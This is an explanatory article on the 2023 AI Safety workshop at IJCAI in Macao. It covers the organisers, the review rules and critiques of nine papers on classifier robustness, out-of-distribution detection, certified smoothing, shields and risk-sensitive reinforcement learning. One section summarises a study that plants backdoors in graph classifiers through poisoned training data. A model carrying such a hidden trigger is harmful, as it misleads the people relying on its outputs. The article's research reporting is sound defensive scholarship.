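# The AISafety 2023 workshop at IJCAI-23 in Macao

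## What the workshop was and who ran it

AISafety 2023 was the fifth Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the oldest general conferences in AI research. It took place in Macao in August 2023 and merged that year with a smaller workshop on safe reinforcement learning. Nine papers from the joint workshop came out that October as volume 3505 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for computer science workshop papers.

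A workshop at a conference like IJCAI is a small meeting on one subject, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. IJCAI 2023 had 29 workshops, 27 tutorials and nine plenary talks, according to AIhub's *What's on the programme at #IJCAI2023* (2023). IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Thirty-Second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains 851 papers. Workshop papers usually report work at an earlier stage, or of narrower interest, than main conference papers, and they go through a lighter review. The AISafety organisers said they were happy to receive papers that IJCAI had rejected.

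Most of the nine workshop papers deal with either classifiers or reinforcement learning (RL) agents. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". RL trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and programs have learned to play Atari games and Go this way. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

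Safety engineering, which is older than any of these, is the discipline of showing that a system such as a car or an aircraft is acceptably safe before and during use. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace what each failure would lead to, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. This method depends on a written specification of what each part is supposed to do, and nobody writes a full one for a classifier that has learned from examples. In their 2023 call for papers, the AISafety organisers described the assumptions of traditional safety engineering as "inadequate" for machine learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. They wanted AI and safety engineering treated as one field, with ethics and law included.

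### The series and its sister at AAAI

The first AISafety workshop also met in Macao, on 11 and 12 August 2019. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) sponsored it, according to CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*. The pandemic delayed the 2020 edition, nominally in Yokohama, to January 2021 and moved it online. The 2021 edition was also online. The workshop met in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022 before returning to Macao in 2023. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, lists Huáscar Espinoza, Xiaowei Huang, Xin Cynthia Chen, José Hernández-Orallo and Richard Mallah as editors of the proceedings of all five editions.

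A sixth edition followed in Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August 2024, without the Safe RL organisers. It seems to have been the last at IJCAI. AISafety is not on IJCAI's published workshop lists for 2025 or 2026, although the 2026 list skips one number. The 2026 programme still included workshops on safe AI agents, reliable generative AI, the safety of AI-generated content and "safe physical AI".

AISafety is separate from SafeAI, a series with almost the same name at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). SafeAI also held its fifth edition in 2023, on 13 and 14 February in Washington, DC. Eight people signed its summary, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), and all eight edited the Macao proceedings six months later. Several questions they put to authors in Washington recur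 nearly word for word in the Macao call. The two series are best understood as the winter and summer meetings of one group.

### Fourteen editors

The title page of the proceedings, CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023), lists fourteen editors but not their roles. The two workshops' calls give the roles.

| Role | Editor | Affiliation in 2023 |
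|---|---|---|
| AISafety organiser | Gabriel Pedroza | Ansys, France |
| AISafety organiser | Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool, UK |
| AISafety organiser | Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| AISafety organiser | Andreas Theodorou | Umeå University, Sweden |
| AISafety organiser | Nikolaos Matragkas | CEA LIST, France |
| AISafety steering committee | Huáscar Espinoza | KDT JU, Belgium |
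| AISafety steering committee | Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin, USA |
| AISafety steering committee | José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València, Spain |
| AISafety steering committee | Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute, USA |
| AISafety steering committee | John McDermid | University of York, UK |
| Safe RL organiser | David Bossens | University of Southampton, UK |
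| Safe RL organiser | Bettina Könighofer | TU Graz, Austria |
| Safe RL organiser | Sebastian Tschiatschek | University of Vienna, Austria |
| Safe RL organiser | Anqi Liu | Johns Hopkins University, USA |

Nine of the fourteen worked at universities, including all four from Safe RL. The other five came from companies, public bodies and a nonprofit. Ansys sells software for simulating engineered products, and Lockheed Martin builds military aircraft. CEA LIST is a French public institute for applied research on digital systems. KDT JU is a partnership through which the European Union and industry fund research on electronic components. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Unlike the other four, it is mainly concerned with future AI far more capable than the driving and flying systems that safety engineers work on. York, McDermid's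 university, shares the engineers' focus and has a long-standing research group on safety-critical systems.

The topics the organisers invited reflect this mix. They include certification and safety standards, as well as the safety of artificial general intelligence and "corrigibility and interruptibility", meaning whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

Eleven of the fourteen editors worked in Europe and three in the United States. None came from an Asian institution, even though the conference was in Macao, and none came from a company that was then building the leading language models.

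The programme committee for the Macao workshop was probably similar to those of SafeAI in February 2023 and AISafety in 2024. The SafeAI committee included people from Airbus, BMW, Audi, Renault, Thales and Nvidia, as well as Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for warnings about advanced AI. Many of the same people, though not Russell, were on the 2024 AISafety committee.

### The merger with Safe RL

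Safe RL is the branch of reinforcement learning that tries to keep an agent from doing damage while it learns and afterwards. Trial and error is harmless in a simulated game, but the Safe RL Workshop's *2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023* points out that with a robot or a power grid, nobody can rerun the experiment after a catastrophe. The organisers defined safety broadly, to include avoiding damage to the agent and its surroundings, major financial or social harm, and breaches of social, ethical or legal norms.

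The first Safe RL workshop was a one-day event at IJCAI 2022. The Safe RL Workshop's *Schedule* listed seven invited talks. In one of them, Chih-Hong Cheng of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS asked the audience how an international safety standard for AI in cars should cover RL. So the two communities already had interests in common before they shared a programme.

The organisers first planned another day of their own for 2023, with six invited talks, according to the Safe RL Workshop's *Safe RL 2023*. After the merger, they had two invited and four contributed speakers within a larger event. They explained in the Safe RL Workshop's *AI Safety* that both committees had agreed a merged programme would be "more compelling". IJCAI may also have pushed for the merger. Its *Call for Workshop Proposals* warned that the conference might ask proposers with overlapping subjects to merge,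 but it is unclear whether it did so in this case.

In the merger, the two groups agreed on a common programme, schedule and date, but each kept its own committee, set its own deadlines and judged its own submissions. A paper on safe RL could therefore get into the Macao programme through either group, under quite different rules.

### Submitting, reviewing and publishing

AISafety invited full technical papers of seven to nine pages, position papers of five to seven pages, and talk proposals, which needed only a one-page abstract. Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. Review was single-blind, meaning that authors did not know who their reviewers were, but reviewers could see the authors' names unless the authors chose to remove them. The organisers extended the submission deadline to 16 May 2023 and promised decisions by 5 June.

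The Safe RL Workshop's *Call for papers* set a much shorter limit of three pages, including references. Review was double-blind, so authors' names were also hidden from reviewers. At least two reviewers judged each submission on relevance, novelty, impact and technical soundness, and authors could not reply to the reviews. The deadline was eight days before AISafety's.

Both workshops required attendance in person. The AISafety organisers wrote that they could not guarantee streaming and that the extra work of a hybrid meeting was "not acceptable". Anyone who submitted a paper or talk implicitly agreed to this, and the only exception the organisers mentioned was a presentation by a third party who was already attending the conference. Authors who lacked the money or visa to travel to Macao therefore had little reason to submit, though it is not known how many stayed away for this reason.

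The nine published papers may not cover everything people heard in Macao, because the two routes had different publication rules. AISafety papers went into the proceedings unless their authors opted out. Some authors had a reason to opt out, because CEUR does not remove papers after publication. Talks based on a one-page abstract had no paper to publish.

Safe RL papers, by contrast, went on the workshop's website by default, and the merger gave authors the option of publishing with CEUR as well. To do so, they had to reformat the paper and confirm that it was original and not under submission elsewhere. The Safe RL organisers had expressly welcomed papers that were also under submission to other venues, because they wanted an overview of current research, but those papers did not meet CEUR's terms.

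### Five sessions and an uncertain date

The published papers fall under five session headings, as dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* records:

1. Robustness of AI through the detection of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) and "unknown unknowns": two papers
2. AI robustness, adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning: three papers
3. AI governance, policy and value alignment: one paper
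4. Safe RL: one paper
5. AI trustworthiness, explainability and testing: two papers

Only two of the nine papers are about reinforcement learning, the one in session 4 and another in session 2. If the four contributed Safe RL talks went ahead as planned, at least two of them have no paper in the volume. The single paper under governance may likewise have been presented alongside talks without papers, or papers that their authors chose not to include in the volume.

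The AISafety 2023 sessions probably left plenty of time for debate. The same core group also organised SafeAI in February 2023 and AISafety 2024, and at both events presenters gave ten-minute talks, a designated discussant criticised the session's papers, and a panel debate with the audience followed.

The organisers' own documents give different dates for the workshop. The Safe RL organisers announced a one-day event on 21 August. The title page of the proceedings gives 21 and 22 August, as does the abstract of the workshop summary, *The IJCAI-23 joint workshop on artificial intelligence safety and safe reinforcement learning* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The AISafety call gives 19 to 21 August, but these were most likely the days IJCAI had set aside for all its workshops, since the following year AISafety advertised 3 to 5 August for a workshop that took place only on 4 August.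 The proceedings are more reliable than the Safe RL notice, because the editors submitted them in late September, after the event, while the notice dates from before it. The Safe RL part may also have taken up only the first of two days.

### How large it was

No submission or acceptance figures for the 2023 workshop have been found, but the meetings before and after it give a rough idea. SafeAI received 48 submissions in Washington and accepted 28 (17 full papers and 11 posters), an acceptance rate of 58%. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, reported 11 submissions and 8 accepted papers, a rate of 72%.

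The Macao workshop published nine papers, including any submitted through Safe RL, which puts it much closer to Jeju than to Washington. A firmer estimate would be unsafe because publication was optional, so the workshop could have accepted, say, fifteen papers and published nine. If selection in Macao was about as mild as in Jeju, acceptance means only that two or three specialists found a paper sound enough to discuss.

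## Experiments on classifiers: unfamiliar inputs, attacks and failure detection

Five of the nine published papers are about how classifiers fail. Most classifiers end in a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into one probability per class. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and engineers often treat that probability as the classifier's confidence. But the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is, so a classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign a photograph of a house number to one of those ten, sometimes with near-total confidence.

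### Discarding the least certain answers

A simple safeguard is to act only on a classifier's confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. In *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) looked for a better way to measure how well this works. The standard tool is the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers and risk is its error rate on those inputs. If low confidence is a good sign of error, risk falls quickly as the operator discards the least certain predictions.

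Researchers usually summarise the risk-coverage curve by the whole area under it. Ao and colleagues object that this includes very low coverages, although few operators would discard more than half of their inputs. They start instead from an "optimal point", where coverage equals the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and 80 are correct. An ideal confidence score would rank the 20 errors as the least certain predictions, so discarding the 20 least certain would leave no errors. If a real score leaves 5 errors among the remaining 80, the error rate is 5/80, or 6.25%. The proposed Trust Index is the accuracy at this point, here 75/80, or about 0.94. An uninformative confidence score would leave about 16 errors, giving an index of 0.80. A companion measure, E-AUoptRC, is the area between the real and ideal curves from the optimal point to full coverage.

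The paper reports these measures for seven classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and four on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On both datasets, the most accurate classifier did not have the highest index.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Trust Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Swin Transformer | 84.39% | 0.901 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 83.46% | 0.906 |
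| ImageNet | ViT | 83.26% | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 74.31% | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 73.69% | 0.886 |

The gaps are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. The index also compares classifiers at different coverages. Out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Swin would answer 844 and get about 84 wrong, while ViT would answer 833 and get about 78 wrong. Swin would give slightly more right and wrong answers, so which is safer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a call to a human.

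Ao and colleagues also argue, not quite correctly, that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have no errors left at the optimal point. Calibration means that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A classifier that gave every answer with 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. In their own tests on a smaller version of ImageNet, a training method called margin-based label smoothing halved the calibration error, from 3.76% to 1.87%, but the Trust Index fell slightly, from 0.821 to 0.817. The index mainly measures how well a classifier ranks errors below correct answers, which is arguably more useful here than calibration.

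### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) call the inputs that lead to such errors "unknown unknowns". These inputs are typically rare and unexpected. The paper studies them in active learning, where a system chooses which examples from a stream are worth paying a person to label.

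Active learning systems often use two measures to choose which inputs to have labelled. One is the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. The other is the input's distance from the average training example, in standard deviations. The proposed method, U3DAL, flags an input when the entropy is below one threshold and the distance is above another, so it needs no labelled examples of unknown unknowns.

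The U3DAL alarm was tested on a 15-class image classifier with 759 photographs from ImageNet-A, an existing collection of images chosen because standard classifiers fail on them. After training on 4,000 labelled images, the classifier got 52% of ordinary validation images right and 12% of the ImageNet-A ones. In its best configuration, U3DAL flagged 122 of the 759 photographs. Two widely used anomaly detectors, local outlier factor and isolation forest, flagged 33 and 23.

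This is weak evidence that U3DAL is the better detector. The authors counted every flag as a success, so a detector that flagged every image would have scored 759. They did not run the comparison on ordinary images, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Loosening the thresholds can only raise the count, and they used the loosest pair they tried when comparing U3DAL with the other detectors. That pair gave a count of 122, while the strictest gave 56. The classifier also got 12% of the test images right, so those were not unknown unknowns by the paper's definition. And U3DAL would miss a confident mistake on an image that resembles the training data.

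Later work has used similar techniques for a different purpose. The method in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (2024) selects a varied set of examples, identifies those likely to belong to new classes, and sends them to human labellers so that the classifier can learn those classes. But some new classes are not worth learning. *SAMOSA* (2025) gives the example of a mammal classifier whose data stream includes bird photographs, which would waste the budget if labelled.

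### Guarantees for unfamiliar images

Researchers usually test a detector of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) by training a classifier on one image collection, showing it images from others, and checking whether its confidence drops. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier is more confident on a random familiar image than on a random unfamiliar one. An adversary makes detection harder by adding a faint pattern to an unfamiliar image to raise the classifier's confidence. Inputs altered to cause errors are called adversarial examples, and people often cannot see the change.

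Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, wanted guarantees against such changes. They built on randomised smoothing, which works as follows. Make many copies of an image, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, run the classifier on all of them and average the outputs. The average defines a new, smoothed classifier. If it gives its top class a probability *p* above one half, its answer stays the same for every altered image within the distance

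R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the l2 norm: square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, R is about 0.32. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker could change a single value by just under 0.32, or all of them by nearly 0.006, which is about one and a half of the 255 steps of brightness on a screen. No attack within that distance can change the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the answer may already have been wrong, and fog or a small rotation can move an image much further than R. The guarantee also holds only for the smoothed classifier, and only with high probability, because *p* has to be estimated. Franco and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

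They prove that no change smaller than R can push the smoothed classifier's top probability above *p* + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(*p*). For *p* = 0.6, this limit on confidence is about 0.80. Above *p* ≈ 0.66 it exceeds 1 and has no effect, so over the full radius it only helps with unfamiliar images on which the classifier already had low confidence.

They also built a detection system, DISTRO, which works in four steps:

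1. Add noise to the image and remove it in a single pass with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to strip noise from pictures. This also removes much of an attacker's pattern.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the cleaned image.
3. Run a second network, the discriminator, on the original image to estimate the probability that it is familiar. Its training allows a guaranteed limit on its output under small changes.
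4. Weight the classifier's output by the familiarity estimate and fill the rest with equal probabilities. With ten classes, a classifier confidence of 0.99 and a familiarity of 0.05, the final confidence is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.14.

DISTRO's reported gains, averaged over thirteen measures, are about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO averages 77.1 and ProoD, the earlier system to which it adds the denoiser, averages 64.1. On CIFAR-100, DISTRO averages 60.0 and the best rival, ATOM, averages 54.4. DISTRO and ProoD perform almost equally without an attacker, but under attack DISTRO's AUC on CIFAR-10 is 83.2% and ProoD's is 64.2%.

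More than half of the CIFAR-10 gain over ProoD comes from three "guaranteed" l2 measures, which are less demanding than the name suggests. They apply the confidence limit to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Because the limit rises whenever *p* does, applying it doesn't change the ranking of the images, so the scores reflect how well smoothed confidence separates the two groups when there is no attack. Images with *p* below one half have no guarantee and get a score of zero, which counts as a success for an unfamiliar image.

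The systems in the main comparison also had different underlying networks. When the authors retrained them all on the same network, DISTRO's lead over ProoD on the same average fell from 13 points to about 9 on CIFAR-10, and from 7 to about 2 on CIFAR-100. (ATOM comes out far ahead of both in the CIFAR-10 rerun, but with a guaranteed score higher than its score under actual attack. By the paper's definitions this is impossible, so that row probably contains an error.)

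In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed that a single denoising pass misestimates the noise and leaves an error in the image equal to the noise level σ times the misestimate. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those in its training data, and the mismatch grows with the noise. Their method searches for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, then trains the classifier on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.75 was 30.6% for an unadapted classifier, 48.8% after training on ordinary denoised images and 54.6% with the new method. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1.5, the shares were 40%, 49% and 56%.

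These experiments concern ordinary classification at noise levels (σ) of 0.25 and above. Franco and colleagues computed their guaranteed detection scores at a σ of only 0.12, where the mismatch should be smaller. But their formula gives a σ of about 0.55 for their attack tests on unfamiliar images, and they put the denoiser in front of a classifier they had not adapted to it. They suggested that fine-tuning the two together might help.

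### A defence without a guarantee

Certificates take a lot of computing, and many defences do without them. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness*, changed only the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They had noticed that when an attack succeeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the winning class tends to be the one that was in second place before. They inferred that a weaker runner-up would make attacks harder. Their loss is

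L = −log *p*ᵧ + τ · d(*p*, *u*),

where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct class, *u* is the uniform distribution, d is the Euclidean distance and τ is a weight. The first term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The second penalises outputs that are far from uniform.

With four classes, *u* is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The output (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) lies √(0.72² + 3 × 0.24²) ≈ 0.83 from *u*, and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) lies 0.52 from it. Cross-entropy is lower for the confident output (0.03 against 0.36), but the total loss is lower for the softer one once τ is above about 1.05.

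This loss is only loosely connected to the observation behind it. If the top probability stays at 0.7, the penalty does discourage a high second-highest probability, since (0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) is at a distance of 0.56, further than an even split of the remainder. But the penalty also lowers the top probability, and in the example above the second-highest rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with about 1.6 million parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and repeated every experiment five times. They attacked the networks with I-FGSM and PGD, which both change the pixels in repeated small steps, within a set limit, in the direction that most increases the loss. The new loss did better against these attacks than ordinary cross-entropy and one alternative on both datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. The paper presents the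 results in graphs and does not give the value of τ.

The paper names no other attacks, and neither of these was designed against the new loss. Adaptive attacks are built with full knowledge of the finished defence, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already called them a necessary part of any defence proposal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

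Earlier work on label smoothing gives another specific reason to doubt that the Macao loss makes classifiers robust. Label smoothing also discourages confident outputs, by training on slightly blurred labels. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way kept 74.83% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, but only 6.86% and 0.15% under two improved versions. A classifier trained on adversarial examples, the usual strong defence, stayed near 50% under all three attacks. Label smoothing had mostly made the standard attack worse at finding misleading images, which still existed close to the originals. The Macao loss is not identical and might have held up better, but without tests against stronger attacks, its results are not good evidence of robustness.

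### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can access the training data does not need to alter inputs so carefully later. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants doctored examples in the training set. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the attacker's trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants.

Yang, Li and colleagues, in *PerCBA*, studied this threat for graph classifiers, which label the items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, partly from their connections. Usually only a few items have labels, and checking them doesn't protect against this attack, which leaves them all unchanged. The researchers altered less than 4% of the training data, and the attack's success rate ranged from 34% to 96.25% across 15 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on clean data never fell by more than about five points, so an ordinary accuracy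 test would probably not reveal the backdoor. The attacker in these experiments had access to a version of the target model, which an outsider might not have. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, reported that backdoors in newer, large pretrained graph models can also survive further training.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

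All five papers tested their methods on public research datasets rather than working products. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they let researchers compare methods under the same conditions. They are better at exposing weaknesses than at showing safety. A backdoor that works in 96% of attempts shows that the weakness exists, at least in that set-up. It is harder to show that a defence is safe, because one that survives two attacks may still fail against a third. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers have broken more than 50 defences published at top venues, and the field responded with public leaderboards that use fixed attack settings. The attacks used in tests can also be poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that certification based on flawed robustness tests may be invalid, and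 introduces a benchmark that ranks attacks by how well they find a model's worst failures.

Even with better attacks, the test images would still differ from the images a system would receive in use. Franco and colleagues took their unfamiliar images from standard collections chosen in advance, including house numbers, textures and random noise. A car's camera will capture things that nobody thought to include, at frequencies no dataset reflects. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) lists several well-documented problems of machine learning evaluation, including benchmark scores that fail to predict practical usefulness, wrong labels, and test data that has leaked into training.

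A detector with a good score can still make too many errors in operation. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. At that setting and without an attacker, DISTRO accepts about 5% of unfamiliar images when trained on CIFAR-10, and 41% when trained on CIFAR-100. It also rejects 5% of familiar images, so a camera taking ten familiar images a second would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the car does after an alarm, such as braking, checking another sensor or handing over to the driver. None of the five papers tests that response.

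## Agents that learn by trial and error, and machine learning as a tool of safety analysis

Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learning (RL) agent takes actions that change the situation it faces next. The Safe RL Workshop had asked for papers on staying within safety limits in changing environments and on making risk-aware decisions. The proceedings contain two RL papers, one on each topic. A third paper uses machine learning to help engineers find where a system fails.

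### Shields in a changing environment

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an RL agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It needs a list of unsafe states and a model of how each action changes the state. Before each step, the shield predicts where every available action would lead, discards those that end in an unsafe state and passes on the best of the rest. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a way to ensure "provable safety". But the proof depends on the model being accurate. If a floor becomes slippery and a robot slides further than the model predicts, the shield can allow moves that end in a collision.

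Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, added a safety margin that grows with the model's error. It works as follows:

1. After each move, compare the state that the model predicted with the state the agent reached.
2. If they differ, use the distance between them as the width of the margin, and put every state within that distance of an unsafe one off limits. If the errors vary, use the largest.
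3. Choose the best action whose predicted result lies outside the margin.
4. Meanwhile, collect 1,000 steps of data and retrain the model on them.
5. Once the model has predicted 800 steps in a row correctly, remove the margin.

Suppose a robot that used to move one tile at a time now slides two, and there is a hole two tiles to its right. The old model predicts that a move to the right will end just before the hole, so an ordinary shield allows the move and the robot falls in. If the robot has already slid once elsewhere, the margin is one tile wide and covers the tile before the hole, so the shield blocks the move.

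The same reasoning holds whenever the model's next error is no larger than the margin. If the robot would land in a hole, the predicted landing place is then inside the margin. This is not a guarantee, because nothing ensures that errors stay that small. The margin comes from past errors, so the first slide after a change happens with no margin.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Frozen Lake, a standard toy task in which a robot crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Their grid had 100 tiles, 16 of them holes. They ran 50 trials of 700 episodes each. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, fell into a hole or took 100 steps. Each action moved the robot one tile for the first 350 episodes, two tiles for the next 200, and one tile again for the last 150. (The paper also gives the middle phase as 150 episodes, but only 200 fits the total.) The researchers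 compared Fear Field with plain Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state, and with Q-learning plus an ordinary shield.

| Method | Unsafe states reached | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.77192% | 130 steps |
| Q-learning with shield | 0.0156% | 6,400 steps |
| Q-learning with shield and Fear Field | 0.00179% | 56,000 steps |

The paper does not define what these are percentages of, but they must be percentages of steps. If they were percentages of episodes, 0.00179% of 35,000 would be less than one fall in total, yet 20 of the 50 Fear Field trials included at least one fall.

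Neither shielded agent fell during the first 350 episodes. Both learned almost five times as fast as plain Q-learning, since falls no longer cut their episodes short. When the floor changed, the ordinary shield let the robot fall until its model reflected the change. Fear Field cut the rate of falls by a factor of almost nine. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining falls to errors in the retrained model.

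With the extra caution, the agent had to abandon its old route and took longer to find a new one, because a one-tile margin around 16 holes can close up to 80 of the 100 tiles. Some of the ninefold improvement may come from longer episodes, which contain more safe steps and so lower the rate of falls per step.

In 2 of the 50 trials, the robot never settled on a route after the floor returned to normal. According to the paper, it kept moving into an unsafe state and so never gathered the data to correct its model. This is hard to reconcile with the fall rate in the table, which allows at most 63 falls across all 50 trials. A fall in each of the last 150 episodes of both trials would make 300. Either the robot fell much less often in those trials than the explanation suggests, or the average excludes those trials.

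*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the same problem without retraining. Its method infers hidden changes in the dynamics from recent steps and adapts both the agent and the shield. It filters actions with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a margin wide enough to cover new ones with a chosen probability. The standard version assumes that new errors resemble old ones, so sudden changes are still hard to handle.

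### Planning for the worst tenth

Fear Field treats a state as either safe or unsafe. But the danger is often a small chance of a large loss, which an agent that maximises its average reward may accept. Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 nine times in ten and a loss of 50 the other time, while option B always gives 3. A has the higher average, 4 against 3, but it loses 50 in the worst tenth of cases.

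*Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, by Zhang and Sjölund, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, A scores −50. At α = 0.5, the worst half of A's outcomes is one-fifth losses and four-fifths gains, so A scores −2. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. A scores higher than B only when α is above about 0.86.

Their agent applies CVaR to safety costs and leaves reward as an average. In state *s* it picks the action *a* that minimises

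−Q(*s*, *a*) + κ · max(0, Γ(*s*, *a*) − *d*),

where Q is the expected future reward, Γ is the CVaR of the future safety cost, *d* is the limit on that cost and κ is a penalty weight. While the risk is within the limit, only reward counts. Beyond it, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, and if κ is large enough, the solution is the same as under a strict limit.

RL systems for continuous actions, such as setting a voltage, usually have two neural networks. A critic estimates how good an action is, and an actor learns to propose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor is necessary because the critic's estimates can have many local optima, and a search that only moves to better-rated actions nearby may stop at one that isn't the best.

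Zhang and Sjölund removed the actor by building critics that are convex, or bowl-shaped, in the action. A convex function has no separate shallow valleys, so moving downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value. To make the critics convex, they allowed only non-negative values for certain weights and used activation functions that are convex and never decrease. Combining convex functions in this way always gives another convex function. The critics can still take any shape as the state varies.

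This guarantees that the agent can find the best action according to its critics. Whether that action is safe depends on how accurate the critics are, and the bowl shape limits what they can represent. For example, a vehicle might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but would hit it by driving straight ahead. A convex cost function can never rate the midpoint between two actions as worse than the average of the two, so if it rates both sides as good, it must also rate driving straight ahead as good.

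The method also assumes that future costs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which makes CVaR easy to compute from a mean and a standard deviation. This assumption can badly understate rare disasters. Option A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. A bell curve would put the average of its worst tenth at about −28, but the true average is −50. The paper's formula also appears to contain an error. As printed, setting α to 0.1 gives the average of the worst 54% of a bell curve. If the code follows the printed formula, the agent was much less cautious than its setting implies.

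The only experiment is a simulation of two connected water tanks. The agent controls the voltage of a pump and tries to hold the lower tank at a target level without letting the upper one rise above 10 cm. Zhang and Sjölund compared their agent with CVaR-TD3, a version with ordinary networks and an actor, over five runs at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. They report the results only as graphs. CVaR-TD3's results varied much more between runs, perhaps because its actor got stuck in poor solutions, though they say careful tuning might fix this. At α = 0.1, their agent kept the level in the upper tank further below 10 cm, and the lower tank ended up slightly further from its target.

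The cost at each step of this task is the upper tank's level minus the 10 cm limit, and these costs are added up over time. Steps below 10 cm have a negative cost, so a long spell at a low level can offset a period above the limit. If later costs were not discounted, an agent could spend 60 steps at 5 cm, then 10 steps at 15 cm, and still satisfy the paper's limit of −250 on the total cost. This could not happen if the cost were zero below 10 cm.

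Later work has also struggled to extend risk-sensitive RL beyond small problems. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) study the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes. They write that unstable training had limited existing methods based on this measure to simple tasks, and they propose a more stable method.

### Explaining where a system fails

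In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2026) argue that trust requires both safety guarantees and an understanding of how a system behaves, and they combine shields with explanations. Bettina Könighofer, one of the co-authors, co-organised the Safe RL part of the Macao workshop.

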